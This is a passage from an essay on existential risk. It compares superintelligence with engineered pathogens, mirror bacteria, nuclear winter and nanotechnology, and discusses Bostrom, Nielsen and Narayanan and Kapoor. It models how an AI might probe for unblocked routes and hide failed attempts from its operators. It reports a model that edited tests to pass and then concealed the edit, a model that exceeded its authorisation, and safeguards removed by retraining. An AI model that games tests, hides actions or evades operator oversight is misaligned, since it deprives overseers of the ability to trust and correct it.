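Some simple arithmetic shows why searching for gaps is so effective. Suppose an AI has 100 possible routes to a harmful goal, and for each route there is a probability of 0.95 that its operators have blocked it. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one is open is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

or about 99.4%. A hazard with only one route would get through 5% of the time. Fourteen routes are enough to give the AI a better than even chance. To hold the total risk from 100 routes down to 5%, the operators would have to leave only about one route in 2,000 open, instead of one in 20.

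Computer security has the same imbalance, because a company must protect every entrance to its network while an intruder needs only one. Soares also compares AI with computer security in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025).

The formula has no term for intelligence. By that formula, a hundred burglars who each tried one door at random would do as well as one burglar who carefully chose 100 doors. A thinking attacker has an advantage only if it can find more routes, pick better ones or learn from those that fail. The 99.4% figure also assumes that the routes are independent and that failed attempts have no consequences.

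As with the twelve routes to power, the routes' chances of being open may be correlated. Suppose all 100 routes require the AI to obtain computers outside its operators' control, and the operators prevent this nine times out of ten. In the other tenth of cases, each route independently has an even chance of being open. The operators still block any given route with probability 0.95, just as before. But now the AI almost always succeeds in that tenth of cases and never in the rest, so its overall chance is about 10%. Operators therefore do better to guard something every route needs than to block each route separately. An intelligent opponent would expect this and look for a route that didn't need outside computers.

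Failed attempts can also give an attacker away. Suppose the AI tries one route at a time, and the operators shut it down for good as soon as they notice a failure. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of success. If *d* is the share of failures that the operators notice, each attempt also has a chance of 0.95 × *d* of ending in a shutdown. Otherwise the AI tries again. With plenty of routes left, its chance of eventually succeeding is roughly

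0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × *d*)

If the operators notice one failure in ten, the AI succeeds about 34% of the time. If they notice half, it succeeds less than 10% of the time. Both figures are far below 99.4%, so operators don't need to catch every failure. But they do need to act on the ones they catch, even when stopping the AI would be expensive.

Soares would say that a superintelligence makes *d* very small. It would recognise which routes its operators were watching and wouldn't try anything until it expected to win. If the operators noticed only one failure in a hundred, its chance would be back up to about 84%. Soares described a small present-day example of hiding, in which an Anthropic model (he thought it was Claude 3.7 Sonnet) cheated on programming tasks by editing the tests its code had to pass. When a user confronted it, it apologised, then edited the tests again and hid the change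 better. The user still caught it, so the example is better evidence that an AI may try to hide things than that it can succeed. Operators have also caught AI agents exceeding their authority, but they can't count the attempts they missed. That makes *d* very hard to estimate for today's systems, and it can't be measured for a superintelligence because none exists.

### Four test cases

If only technologies that can outthink their operators could end humanity, then technologies that can't plan should be unable to kill everyone. The table compares four technologies by whether they can plan and whether they could kill everyone. Nobody has yet built the self-replicating machine, which would copy itself using materials around it.

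| Technology | Does it adapt? | Does it plan? | Does it need a human will behind it? | Could it kill everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermonuclear arsenal | No | No | Yes, someone has to launch it, though a false alarm might prompt them to | Unlikely, though a nuclear winter might |
| Engineered pathogen | Yes, through evolution | No | Someone has to make it, but an accident could release it and it then spreads unaided | In theory |
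| Self-replicating machine | Only if its copies vary and pass on the differences | No | Someone has to build the first one | In theory |
| Superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Someone has to build it, but it could then act on aims of its own | In theory |

The nuclear arsenal is a weaker counterexample than it looks. The destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), but killing everyone would require more than destroying cities. The usual explanation of how a nuclear war could do so is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) mentions widespread famine and human extinction as possible results. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, researchers at RAND,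 an American research organisation, considered nuclear war an unlikely route to extinction and pandemics a bigger threat. One of them, Michael Vermeer, still wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war were more tangible concerns to him than AI doom. A war that left survivors could also be existential if they never recovered, and future arsenals could be much larger than today's.

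An engineered pathogen is a better counterexample. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes one that people might design to spread faster, resist treatment, lie dormant for longer and kill nearly everyone it infects. Without very substantial preparations, a single release could kill most people on Earth. People in isolated places might survive and rebuild, but a good chance of that doesn't show that only technologies that can outthink their operators can end humanity. Defenders of that claim need a reason why a pathogen could never kill everyone, or leave too few people to recover, and they haven't supplied one.

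Evolution lets a pathogen adapt without thought. A virus makes random errors when it copies itself, and if a drug stops most of the copies, the few that happen to resist it spread. To a doctor, this can look as though the virus had searched for a gap in the treatment. In terms of the hundred routes, the virus makes so many blind attempts that it hardly matters if nearly all of them fail.

But evolution can't plan ahead. It favours whatever spreads well under present conditions, so it can't prepare a virus for a vaccine that nobody has used yet, hold back a deadly mutation until governments relax, or send the virus after the last survivors on an island. A hostile superintelligence might do all of these things. The comparison therefore supports the view that a threat that can think is worse than one that only evolves, but it doesn't show that evolving threats are safe.

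A self-replicating machine might not need to adapt at all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes biology as evidence that people could in theory build machines that copy themselves rapidly and have no natural predators or diseases. Such a machine might use up what living things depend on without outwitting anyone. Nobody knows whether people could build one, but superintelligence is hypothetical too, so a person who fears it can't dismiss another danger just for being hypothetical.

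The claim about defences fits these cases better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of stockpiling hazmat suits to prepare for a terrible pathogen, and a suit that works against one virus should work against most others. A pathogen can't learn to open the suit, but a superintelligence might persuade someone to open it, or use a weapon that the suit doesn't stop. Even so, a defence that would work in principle won't protect anyone unless factories make it in time.

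AI itself also poses a problem for the strongest claim. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could conceivably cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. If so, even an AI system that can't outthink its operators could threaten everyone.

### When a person does the planning

A malicious operator can supply the planning that a weapon lacks. A man who wants to kill everyone and can make dangerous viruses could release one, watch how governments respond, and choose the next to exploit whatever they did badly. Together, the man and the virus would behave much like the opponent in the hundred-routes calculation, even though the virus can't think.

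The virus is dangerous because it does what its operator wants, even though it never outthinks him. The claim seems to presuppose that operators are always on the side of the potential victims. If an operator wants to kill everybody, a perfectly reliable technology is more dangerous than an unreliable one.

Academic writing on AI risk already considers threats from AI that cannot outthink its operators. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes two main ways in which AI might lead to human extinction. People could use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, such as novel pathogens, or a superintelligence could itself be the danger. Only the second requires AI that can outthink people, since an AI that answers questions well could be enough for the first. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add competition to deploy AI and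 failures within organisations, and argue that none of this requires a conscious or hostile machine.

A defender of the claim can reply that the danger still came from an intelligence, because the man with the viruses was the one looking for gaps and the viruses were just his means. This is true of the story, but if a human mind counts, the claim becomes that a technology threatens everyone only if an intelligent being makes it or uses it. Every technology meets that condition, so the claim can't help anyone decide which ones to fear.

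An accident shows the difficulty more clearly. Suppose a laboratory worker unknowingly catches an engineered virus and takes it home, without anyone having planned harm. A defender of the claim would have to point to the intelligence of whoever designed the virus, perhaps years earlier for a vaccine study. By that standard, no technological disaster could count against the claim, because people design every technology.

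A more useful reply is to compare the two sides' abilities. The man with the viruses faces doctors, police and scientists who are as intelligent as he is and vastly outnumber him, whereas people facing a superintelligence would all be less capable than their opponent. This is a good reason to fear the superintelligence more if the two attacks are otherwise equally likely. But the man could still succeed without being cleverer than the defenders, if they have left even one serious gap and he happens to find it.

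### What Yudkowsky and Soares say about other technologies

The best-known advocates of the intelligence view don't claim that only thinking machines could end humanity. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky treated nanotechnology as a separate danger. He worried a great deal about plans to build nanotechnology shields before anyone built the weapons, because attacking usually takes less sophisticated technology than defending. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and no shield can stop a nuclear explosion, so countries rely on the threat of retaliation. He wanted safe AI to come first because it would help people deal with nanotechnology, but he couldn't see how nanotechnology would help them make AI safe. One LessWrong commenter reported that Yudkowsky often named nanotechnology as the risk he would work on if he knew AI was impossible.

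His point about nuclear explosions also complicates the claim about defences. If a defence has to block the blast, no defence works against a nuclear bomb, even though it can't think. If deterrence and treaties count as defences, nuclear weapons are no longer an exception, but that raises the question of whether similar arrangements could stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Soares expects no defence to hold once a superintelligence exists, but he thinks such arrangements could stop people from building one. He wants a global ban, with countries monitoring AI chips and data centres much as they monitor nuclear facilities.

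Soares came closest to the strongest claim when he said it would be a tragedy to block promising new technologies and then allow "the one that was actually lethal". But he had just been talking about supersonic flight and nuclear power, not pathogens. In the same interview, he cited the spread of nuclear weapons as a case where humanity had seemed to be rushing towards its own destruction but stopped. Campaigners make similar comparisons. *Taking control* (2023), which calls for policies to prevent extinction from advanced AI, cites in support the 2023 statement that put AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war.

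Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not oppose technology in general. In *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they support nuclear energy, research to make people more intelligent, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. If an invention endangers only customers who understand the risks, they would let the customers decide. They even defend some technologies that hurt bystanders, such as the coal that gave Londoners lung cancer while Britain industrialised, because they think the world ended up better off.

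They say they treat AI differently because of "scope". They distinguish gambling with your own life from gambling with your customers' lives, and both from gambling with the lives of bystanders or the whole human species. They add that the gamble is worse when a field is as immature as AI and the odds are as bad as they believe.

That reason applies whether or not the technology can think. Someone who created a virus capable of killing everyone would also be putting the whole species at risk, in a field where a single mistake could be the last. Yudkowsky and Soares have other arguments for putting superintelligence first, chiefly that it would pursue its own goals and hide its intentions. But a government that accepted their point about scope would also have to stop people from making that virus, even if its makers thought they could control it.

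## The case for worrying about particular technologies

People who focus on particular technologies think the danger starts with facts about what is physically possible. For example, biology determines whether anyone could make a virus that kills everybody, and the same limits apply to a cult's chemist, a careless student and a superintelligence. If there is an easy way to kill most of humanity, someone or something may eventually find it, and everyone else is in danger whether the finder is brilliant, malicious or only curious.

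In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) defines a "recipe for ruin" as a simple, inexpensive recipe that a small group with typical education and resources could follow, and that would do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. A hydrogen bomb is devastating but doesn't meet the definition, because only a state can build one. Fire doesn't meet it either, because although anyone can light one, it burns out before doing damage on that scale.

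### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than care or wisdom.

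Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction during a walk in 1933. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough. Szilard couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed every physics department, the dismissed students would have tried to guess the reason. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might have tried to confiscate the world's glass and batteries after the first few cities were destroyed, enforcing the ban with police raids and executions on the spot.

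The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises the example. It holds that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses that phrase for roughly the world as it is now, in which states can't watch everyone closely enough to stop every small group from doing something nearly everybody opposes. No reliable mechanism makes countries cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

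Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could still recover from losing 15% of its population, about 1.2 billion people, so a black ball may pose a catastrophic risk without posing an existential one. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe, but he uses a lower threshold because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic measures such as mass surveillance. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false.

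### Four kinds of vulnerability

The easy bomb is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the few people willing to destroy civilisation, will almost certainly devastate it. If one person in ten million would set off such a bomb, a world of eight billion people contains 800 who would. The harder a weapon is to make, the more damage each use must do for the weapon to count as a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device. Most cities in that world would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a germ that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would probably last only a few years.

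A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors a reason to use destructive power they already have. During the Cold War, each superpower hid missiles on submarines, so neither could destroy the other's whole arsenal in a surprise attack. If submarines had been easy to track, whoever struck first might have survived almost unharmed, and fear of being struck first could have been enough to start a war. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many actors each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe. Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C, while everyone still has a reason to keep driving.

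Type-0 covers accidents that nobody could have been expected to foresee. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it wouldn't. In 1954 American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo test and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. If Teller's colleagues had made a mistake of that size about the atmosphere, the first nuclear test would have killed everyone in 1945.

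Only the Type-1 cases are recipes for ruin, since the others don't require anything cheap. Nor do the others require a machine that thinks. But under Bostrom's definition, the danger depends on governance as well as technology, because the same invention could be a black ball in a badly governed world and a grey one in a world that could police it.

### Why faster research raises the risk

Bostrom doesn't say how likely a black ball is. Suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000 for each discovery, and that the discoveries are independent. The chance of drawing at least one black ball in *n* discoveries is then

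1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 9.5% for 100 discoveries and 63% for 1,000. If researchers made ten such discoveries a year, they would run the 9.5% risk over a decade. If AI made research ten times as fast, the risk over the same decade would be 63%, even if every AI did exactly what its operators asked.

However, the same 1,000 discoveries would carry the same 63% risk if people made them over a century. Faster research brings the danger sooner, but it increases the total risk only if protection takes time that faster research doesn't shorten. This is true of protection that depends on building a factory, which takes months, or negotiating a treaty, which takes years.

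The result also depends heavily on the risk per discovery, which nobody knows. At one in a million, 1,000 discoveries would carry a total risk of only 0.1%. Past survival is weak evidence that the risk is this low, because even at 1 in 1,000 a civilisation would get through its first 1,000 discoveries unharmed 37% of the time. It is still some evidence, because an invention that killed 15% of people would have left plenty of witnesses, even though one that killed everyone would have left none.

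Discovery isn't random, so intelligence affects which technologies people find. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen considers the argument that no easily made form of ice could freeze the oceans, because chance would have produced it by now. He replies that chance has tried only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange water molecules, and that someone who understood water deeply could aim for the dangerous ones. Intelligence would help people who wanted a dangerous technology find one sooner than a blind search would, and it might help others see which research to avoid.

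Nielsen also sketches a planet whose inhabitants wouldn't know they were in danger. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have probably never seen a fire. Once they learn enough chemistry, one of them makes a little oxygen and a strong spark. The magnesium ignites, and the heat splits the carbon dioxide, releasing more oxygen to feed the flames. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the sketch makes it easier to see how a recipe for ruin could look absurd until shortly before its discovery, and how its existence could depend on accidents of a planet's history as well as on the laws of physics.

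People's opinions about the urn seem to depend on their training. Nielsen suspects that physicists and chemists find recipes for ruin more plausible than economists do because they have seen simple rules produce nuclear explosions. He thinks someone will probably discover such a recipe if research continues under present institutions, but he admits he can't prove it, and the better evidence comes from particular candidate recipes.

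### Engineered pathogens

Many people regard an engineered pathogen as the most imminent of these dangers. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) points out that viruses already exist with each of the traits that would make a pandemic worse, and that biologists are gradually getting better at combining them. Nobody knows whether a single virus could have all of these traits. The paper's evidence that very high death rates are possible comes from animals. In the 2000s, researchers accidentally engineered a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and one strain of myxoma virus kills nearly every European rabbit it infects.

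European rabbits still exist, however. To cause extinction, a virus that kills nearly everyone it infects must also reach nearly everyone, which gets harder as the survivors become fewer and further apart. Out of eight billion people, a virus that killed 99% would leave 80 million, and one that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000. Some of them would live on remote islands or have an inherited resistance. Nielsen doesn't find this very reassuring, because failed infrastructure and war would keep killing survivors. But people lived without infrastructure for most of their history, so its collapse wouldn't necessarily kill all the survivors. The evidence that one engineered virus could cause a catastrophe is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it could cause extinction. Several viruses released one after another would be a more serious threat to the last survivors.

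### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. Life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every one of these molecules reversed. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), evolution can't produce such an organism, because small steps can't reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, and nobody has reported making one.

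Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria both recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, and most antibiotics also depend on the handedness of those molecules. A mirror bacterium's molecules would have the opposite handedness, so it might escape all three defences and infect people, animals and plants. It could also live in the wider environment, so it wouldn't die out for lack of human hosts, and distance might not protect an island for long. WHO thinks people could probably develop new drugs and vaccines for themselves but would struggle to make and distribute enough, and that they probably couldn't protect every other affected species. If crops died, people who had never caught the infection could starve.

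In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries set out these risks in the journal *Science* and urged that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the scientists had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the signatories included recipients of a large American grant to build mirror cells. Scientists seldom call for bans on their own research, which makes this warning more credible than one from people with nothing to lose.

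Other scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus (*"Mirror life is a very, very bad idea"*) that short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also said that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects drug-resistant natural germs to be a much worse problem. Mirror bacteria might also starve, since much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness, although some bacteria can live on simple molecules that have no handedness.

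*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports computer simulations in which few existing antibiotics worked on mirror targets, but calls the evidence about immune systems less certain. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, is offering grants for laboratory tests that would not involve building anything close to a mirror organism. Until such tests are done, the argument that mirror organisms could cause extinction rests on inference from how ordinary molecules behave.

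Funders and scientific bodies have mostly responded by issuing statements and refusing money. Ireland found that several American funders had ruled out funding work aimed at mirror life, while Britain's main public research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but by February 2026 no major scientific body had imposed one. The following month, according to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to build, allowing more people to attempt it.

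That summer, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues at RAND (2026) went further. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, they argue that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterward. They want the United States to promise never to make one, even if it suspects another country of trying, and to seek cooperation with China first. They also expect some scientists to go ahead anyway, either because they reject the warnings or because they believe they could control the risk. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, raises the harder problem that rules for legitimate researchers don't bind people who want a catastrophe.

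Mirror bacteria are the best example for the technology view. The danger they pose doesn't depend on a machine more intelligent than people. Well-meaning scientists were working towards them out of curiosity, with public money, and nobody had thoroughly assessed the risks until the scientists did so themselves. The danger isn't immediate, since WHO expects that creating mirror bacteria will take at least another decade, large investments and major technical advances.

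### Nuclear war and nuclear winter

Nuclear weapons have been able to devastate civilisation for decades. Bostrom puts the peak at 70,000 warheads in 1986 and notes that war planners at the time largely ignored nuclear winter. A nuclear winter would occur only if burning cities pushed enough soot high above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out. The resulting famine could kill far more people than the explosions. It would cause extinction only if it also killed the last communities with fish, stored food or a climate mild enough to grow food. That is much harder, and experts still dispute whether any war could do it.

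Cheaper weapons would make a large war more likely. Nielsen calculates that electricity with the same energy as a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000, whereas the project that produced the first atomic bombs cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way to make a bomb that was so simple he didn't want to describe it. McPhee's book prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is hard to obtain.

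If somebody found an easy way to make that material, thousands of groups might acquire bombs. Nielsen doesn't think their bombs would threaten human survival directly, but he fears that one of them could draw the major powers into a full nuclear exchange. The risk of extinction would still depend on the nuclear winter that followed. A discovery about materials could therefore greatly change the chance of war while leaving the chance that anyone survives it about the same.

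### Molecular nanotechnology

The fear of tiny self-copying machines rests on how quickly doubling adds up. If a machine weighed a trillionth of a gram, and it and its copies each made a new copy every hour, their combined weight would double hourly. After about 100 doublings, or just over four days, they would weigh a trillion tonnes, roughly the dry weight of all life on Earth.

Some bacteria double faster than that but haven't consumed the planet, because they run out of food and energy and other organisms eat them. A machine might have no predators, but it would still need energy and the right atoms, and it would have to spread from one place to the next. Nobody has built a machine of that size that can copy itself, even in a laboratory with pure ingredients.

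Nielsen replies that something like grey goo has happened on Earth at least twice, at the origin of life and during the great oxygenation event. In the second case, microbes filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life at the time. Both cases show that things too simple to think can transform a planet by copying themselves. But they are poor evidence of a sudden catastrophe, because the oxygen took many millions of years to build up.

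An easily made replicator would be especially dangerous if it were what Nielsen calls a dominant recipe for ruin, one that is extremely difficult to defend against no matter what other technologies people have. His extreme example, which he considers implausible, is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. The only protection would be to suppress the research that led to it. He finds an easily made and hard-to-stop form of grey goo plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for dangerous pathogens.

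### Nielsen's argument that control is secondary

Nielsen worries about these dangers now because a superintelligence might quickly find recipes for ruin that people would have taken centuries to find, or would never have found. It would also help people with little training carry them out. If superintelligence didn't seem near, he would probably leave these dangers to future generations.

Nielsen's argument begins with the dual use of knowledge. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, and it also helped make nuclear weapons possible. Nielsen thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the dangerous knowledge, because both came from the same understanding of matter. A superintelligence would understand far more than any physicist, so he expects it to bring both benefits and dangers on a larger scale. He concludes that the danger lies in the power that comes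 with deep understanding, regardless of who holds it. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous harm if it took orders from a doomsday cult.

Nielsen uses the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to answer the common objection that nobody really wants to end the world. Founded in 1987, the cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them well educated and some with scientific training. It predicted that a nuclear war between Japan and the United States would destroy most of humanity in 1997 and spare its own members. After the cult failed to win political power in 1990, its leaders set out to bring about the apocalypse. They started chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought an Australian sheep station where they could look for uranium. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend, who writes that police found enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill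 over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens and harmed thousands.

Aum Shinrikyo is good evidence that Bostrom's apocalyptic residual exists and can attract chemists. The cult killed a few dozen people out of four million potential victims, which suggests how much the practical difficulties protected people. Sarin doesn't copy itself, so the cult would have had to deliver it to each victim. A superintelligent adviser could have told the leaders to choose a different weapon and explained how to make it work. Nielsen worries that AI might greatly increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

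Many people who fear superintelligence work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) thinks this work may hasten the danger, because it makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments, whose money pays for more powerful systems. He compares alignment methods with the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, since nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. Similarly, he argues, ChatGPT would have attracted little attention if it had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users could easily get to do terrible things.

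In 2023 Nielsen was torn about whether people should do alignment work, partly because refusing to do it might lose humanity's only chance of safe systems. By 2025 he wrote that if the dual use of knowledge is the fundamental problem, alignment work will ultimately be counterproductive. He doesn't deny that an AI could go rogue, but he objects that the attention paid to rogue AI leads people who find it implausible to dismiss existential risk altogether, and people who find it plausible to neglect dangerous technologies.

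OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorisation, supports part of his argument, since better control would have helped OpenAI sell the model. But the example also shows what alignment is for, because a model that exceeds its authority can do harm before anyone sells it.

Nielsen is right that obedience doesn't make a powerful system harmless, but it doesn't follow that control is secondary. If the only superintelligence belonged to people who wanted humanity to survive, humanity's survival could depend on whether it obeyed them. Control matters less when anyone can obtain a superintelligence, because the amount of harm then depends on the least responsible owner. Nielsen's conclusion therefore depends on his belief that the technology will spread.

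### Whether a superintelligence could supply the defences

The best objection, in Nielsen's view, is that people would have better defences by the time they faced these technologies. Governments could screen orders for genetic material, police could watch for plots, and an aligned superintelligence could help them. If a cult's AI can design a virus, a government's AI could design the vaccine, detect the outbreak early and work out which laboratory made the virus. The defenders would also have far more money and computers than the cult. Yudkowsky's hope that safe AI would help with nanotechnology relies on the same idea.

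History gives the objection some support. People usually allow an innovation and deal with its problems as they appear, and Nielsen accepts that this has worked for thousands of technologies. For example, countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Nielsen expects this approach to keep working in the short term, but he doubts that institutions will keep up over a longer period, because capabilities may jump. He also shares Yudkowsky's worry that defence may be harder than attack. Jumps in capabilities can be hard to foresee. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and called himself an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

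Nielsen's main reply is that an AI consists largely of ideas, so once one group has shown how to build a safe superintelligence, others can use those ideas to build an unsafe one. Some will do so through incompetence, and others because they disagree about what the system should refuse to tell people, as armies and many open-source developers already do. Removing safeguards is also cheaper than adding them. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to give far more help with pandemic agents. Nuclear weapons need rare materials that inspectors can track, but the cost of building an AI of any given ability keeps falling.

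Suppose that 100 organisations each have a superintelligence, and each has a 99% chance of never letting it help with a recipe for ruin. If the chances are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 37%. Alignment would have to work for every system anyone ever built. It seems to Nielsen that this would require watching everybody who might build one. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about cheap weapons in general, and both recognise that such surveillance could easily become oppressive.

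Proliferation ensures that attackers will have powerful AI, but they could still lose. Defenders might get theirs years earlier and use the time to stockpile protective suits, install sensors and improve the air filters in buildings. Whether that would be enough depends on the weapon. Suits and filters work against most airborne viruses, so an early start could help a great deal against such pathogens. Mirror bacteria could also infect animals and plants, and nobody could filter the air for every wild animal and wheat field. WHO doubts that other species could be protected from them, but its doubts concern human defenders with human tools. A superintelligence might do better, though its best advice could still be to prevent anyone from creating mirror bacteria.

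## The case that AI is a tool people can keep under control

Nielsen and Yudkowsky disagree about what would make a superintelligence dangerous, but both think people may soon have to live with one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the concept of superintelligence is too muddled to plan around. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They argue that keeping it under control will require neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough.

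In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform the economy over several decades, and they object to treating it as a separate species that will decide its own future.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion, which people often confuse. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, such as coding assistants. Diffusion is the slow process by which people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. For example, factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric dynamos saw little benefit for nearly forty years, because they had to rebuild their factories around the production line and train workers differently.

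Safety concerns slow the spread of AI further. The software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. The program AlphaZero could teach itself chess in hours because its mistakes harmed nobody, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades of cautious trials.

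This matters for existential risk because Narayanan and Kapoor think harm comes mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. If they are right, some time will pass after a dangerous ability appears before it is used in anything important, and people can use that time to add protections.

Criminals, however, don't have to rebuild a factory before using a new tool. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), explaining that only their argument about jobs relies on slow diffusion. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from an ability. Programs that find security flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years and are free to download, yet they have become core tools for defenders, who can test their own systems before anyone attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet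 was rougher, with 15-year-olds bringing down major websites. But websites can be restored, whereas if defenders needed a few bad years to catch up with engineered pathogens, many people might die in the meantime.

### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure, and they doubt that anyone can place different species on a single scale of it. They focus instead on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. Yudkowsky attributed humans' power over lions to thinking, but Narayanan and Kapoor think human power comes from knowledge and tools. These let people alter the planet's climate with much the same brains as their distant ancestors had. They count AI among those tools.

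Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI acting alone with people who use AI, and they expect the people to keep up in most work. Chess is an exception because it depends so heavily on fast calculation that a strong player with a chess program can hardly do better than play the program's moves. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that experiments in which an AI persuades people to give a small bonus to charity don't test the prediction about persuasion, because people often give to charity anyway.

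Much depends on how many other activities turn out to be like chess. Where a person can't improve on the AI's choice, "people with AI" are just following its recommendations, and they remain in control only if they would notice a bad one.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear that AI will become capable enough to gain great power and that people will then lose control of it. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to ensure that it will use its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from gaining that power. An AI that can't spend money, reach other computers or approve its own requests can do little damage directly, however well it reasons, although it might still persuade someone to act for it.

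### Control without a breakthrough

Discussions of control often focus on training an AI to have the right aims and on having a person approve everything it does. Narayanan and Kapoor think such training is too brittle to be the main defence. They also expect that a person who must approve everything will either start approving without looking or lose business to a competitor who has dropped the check.

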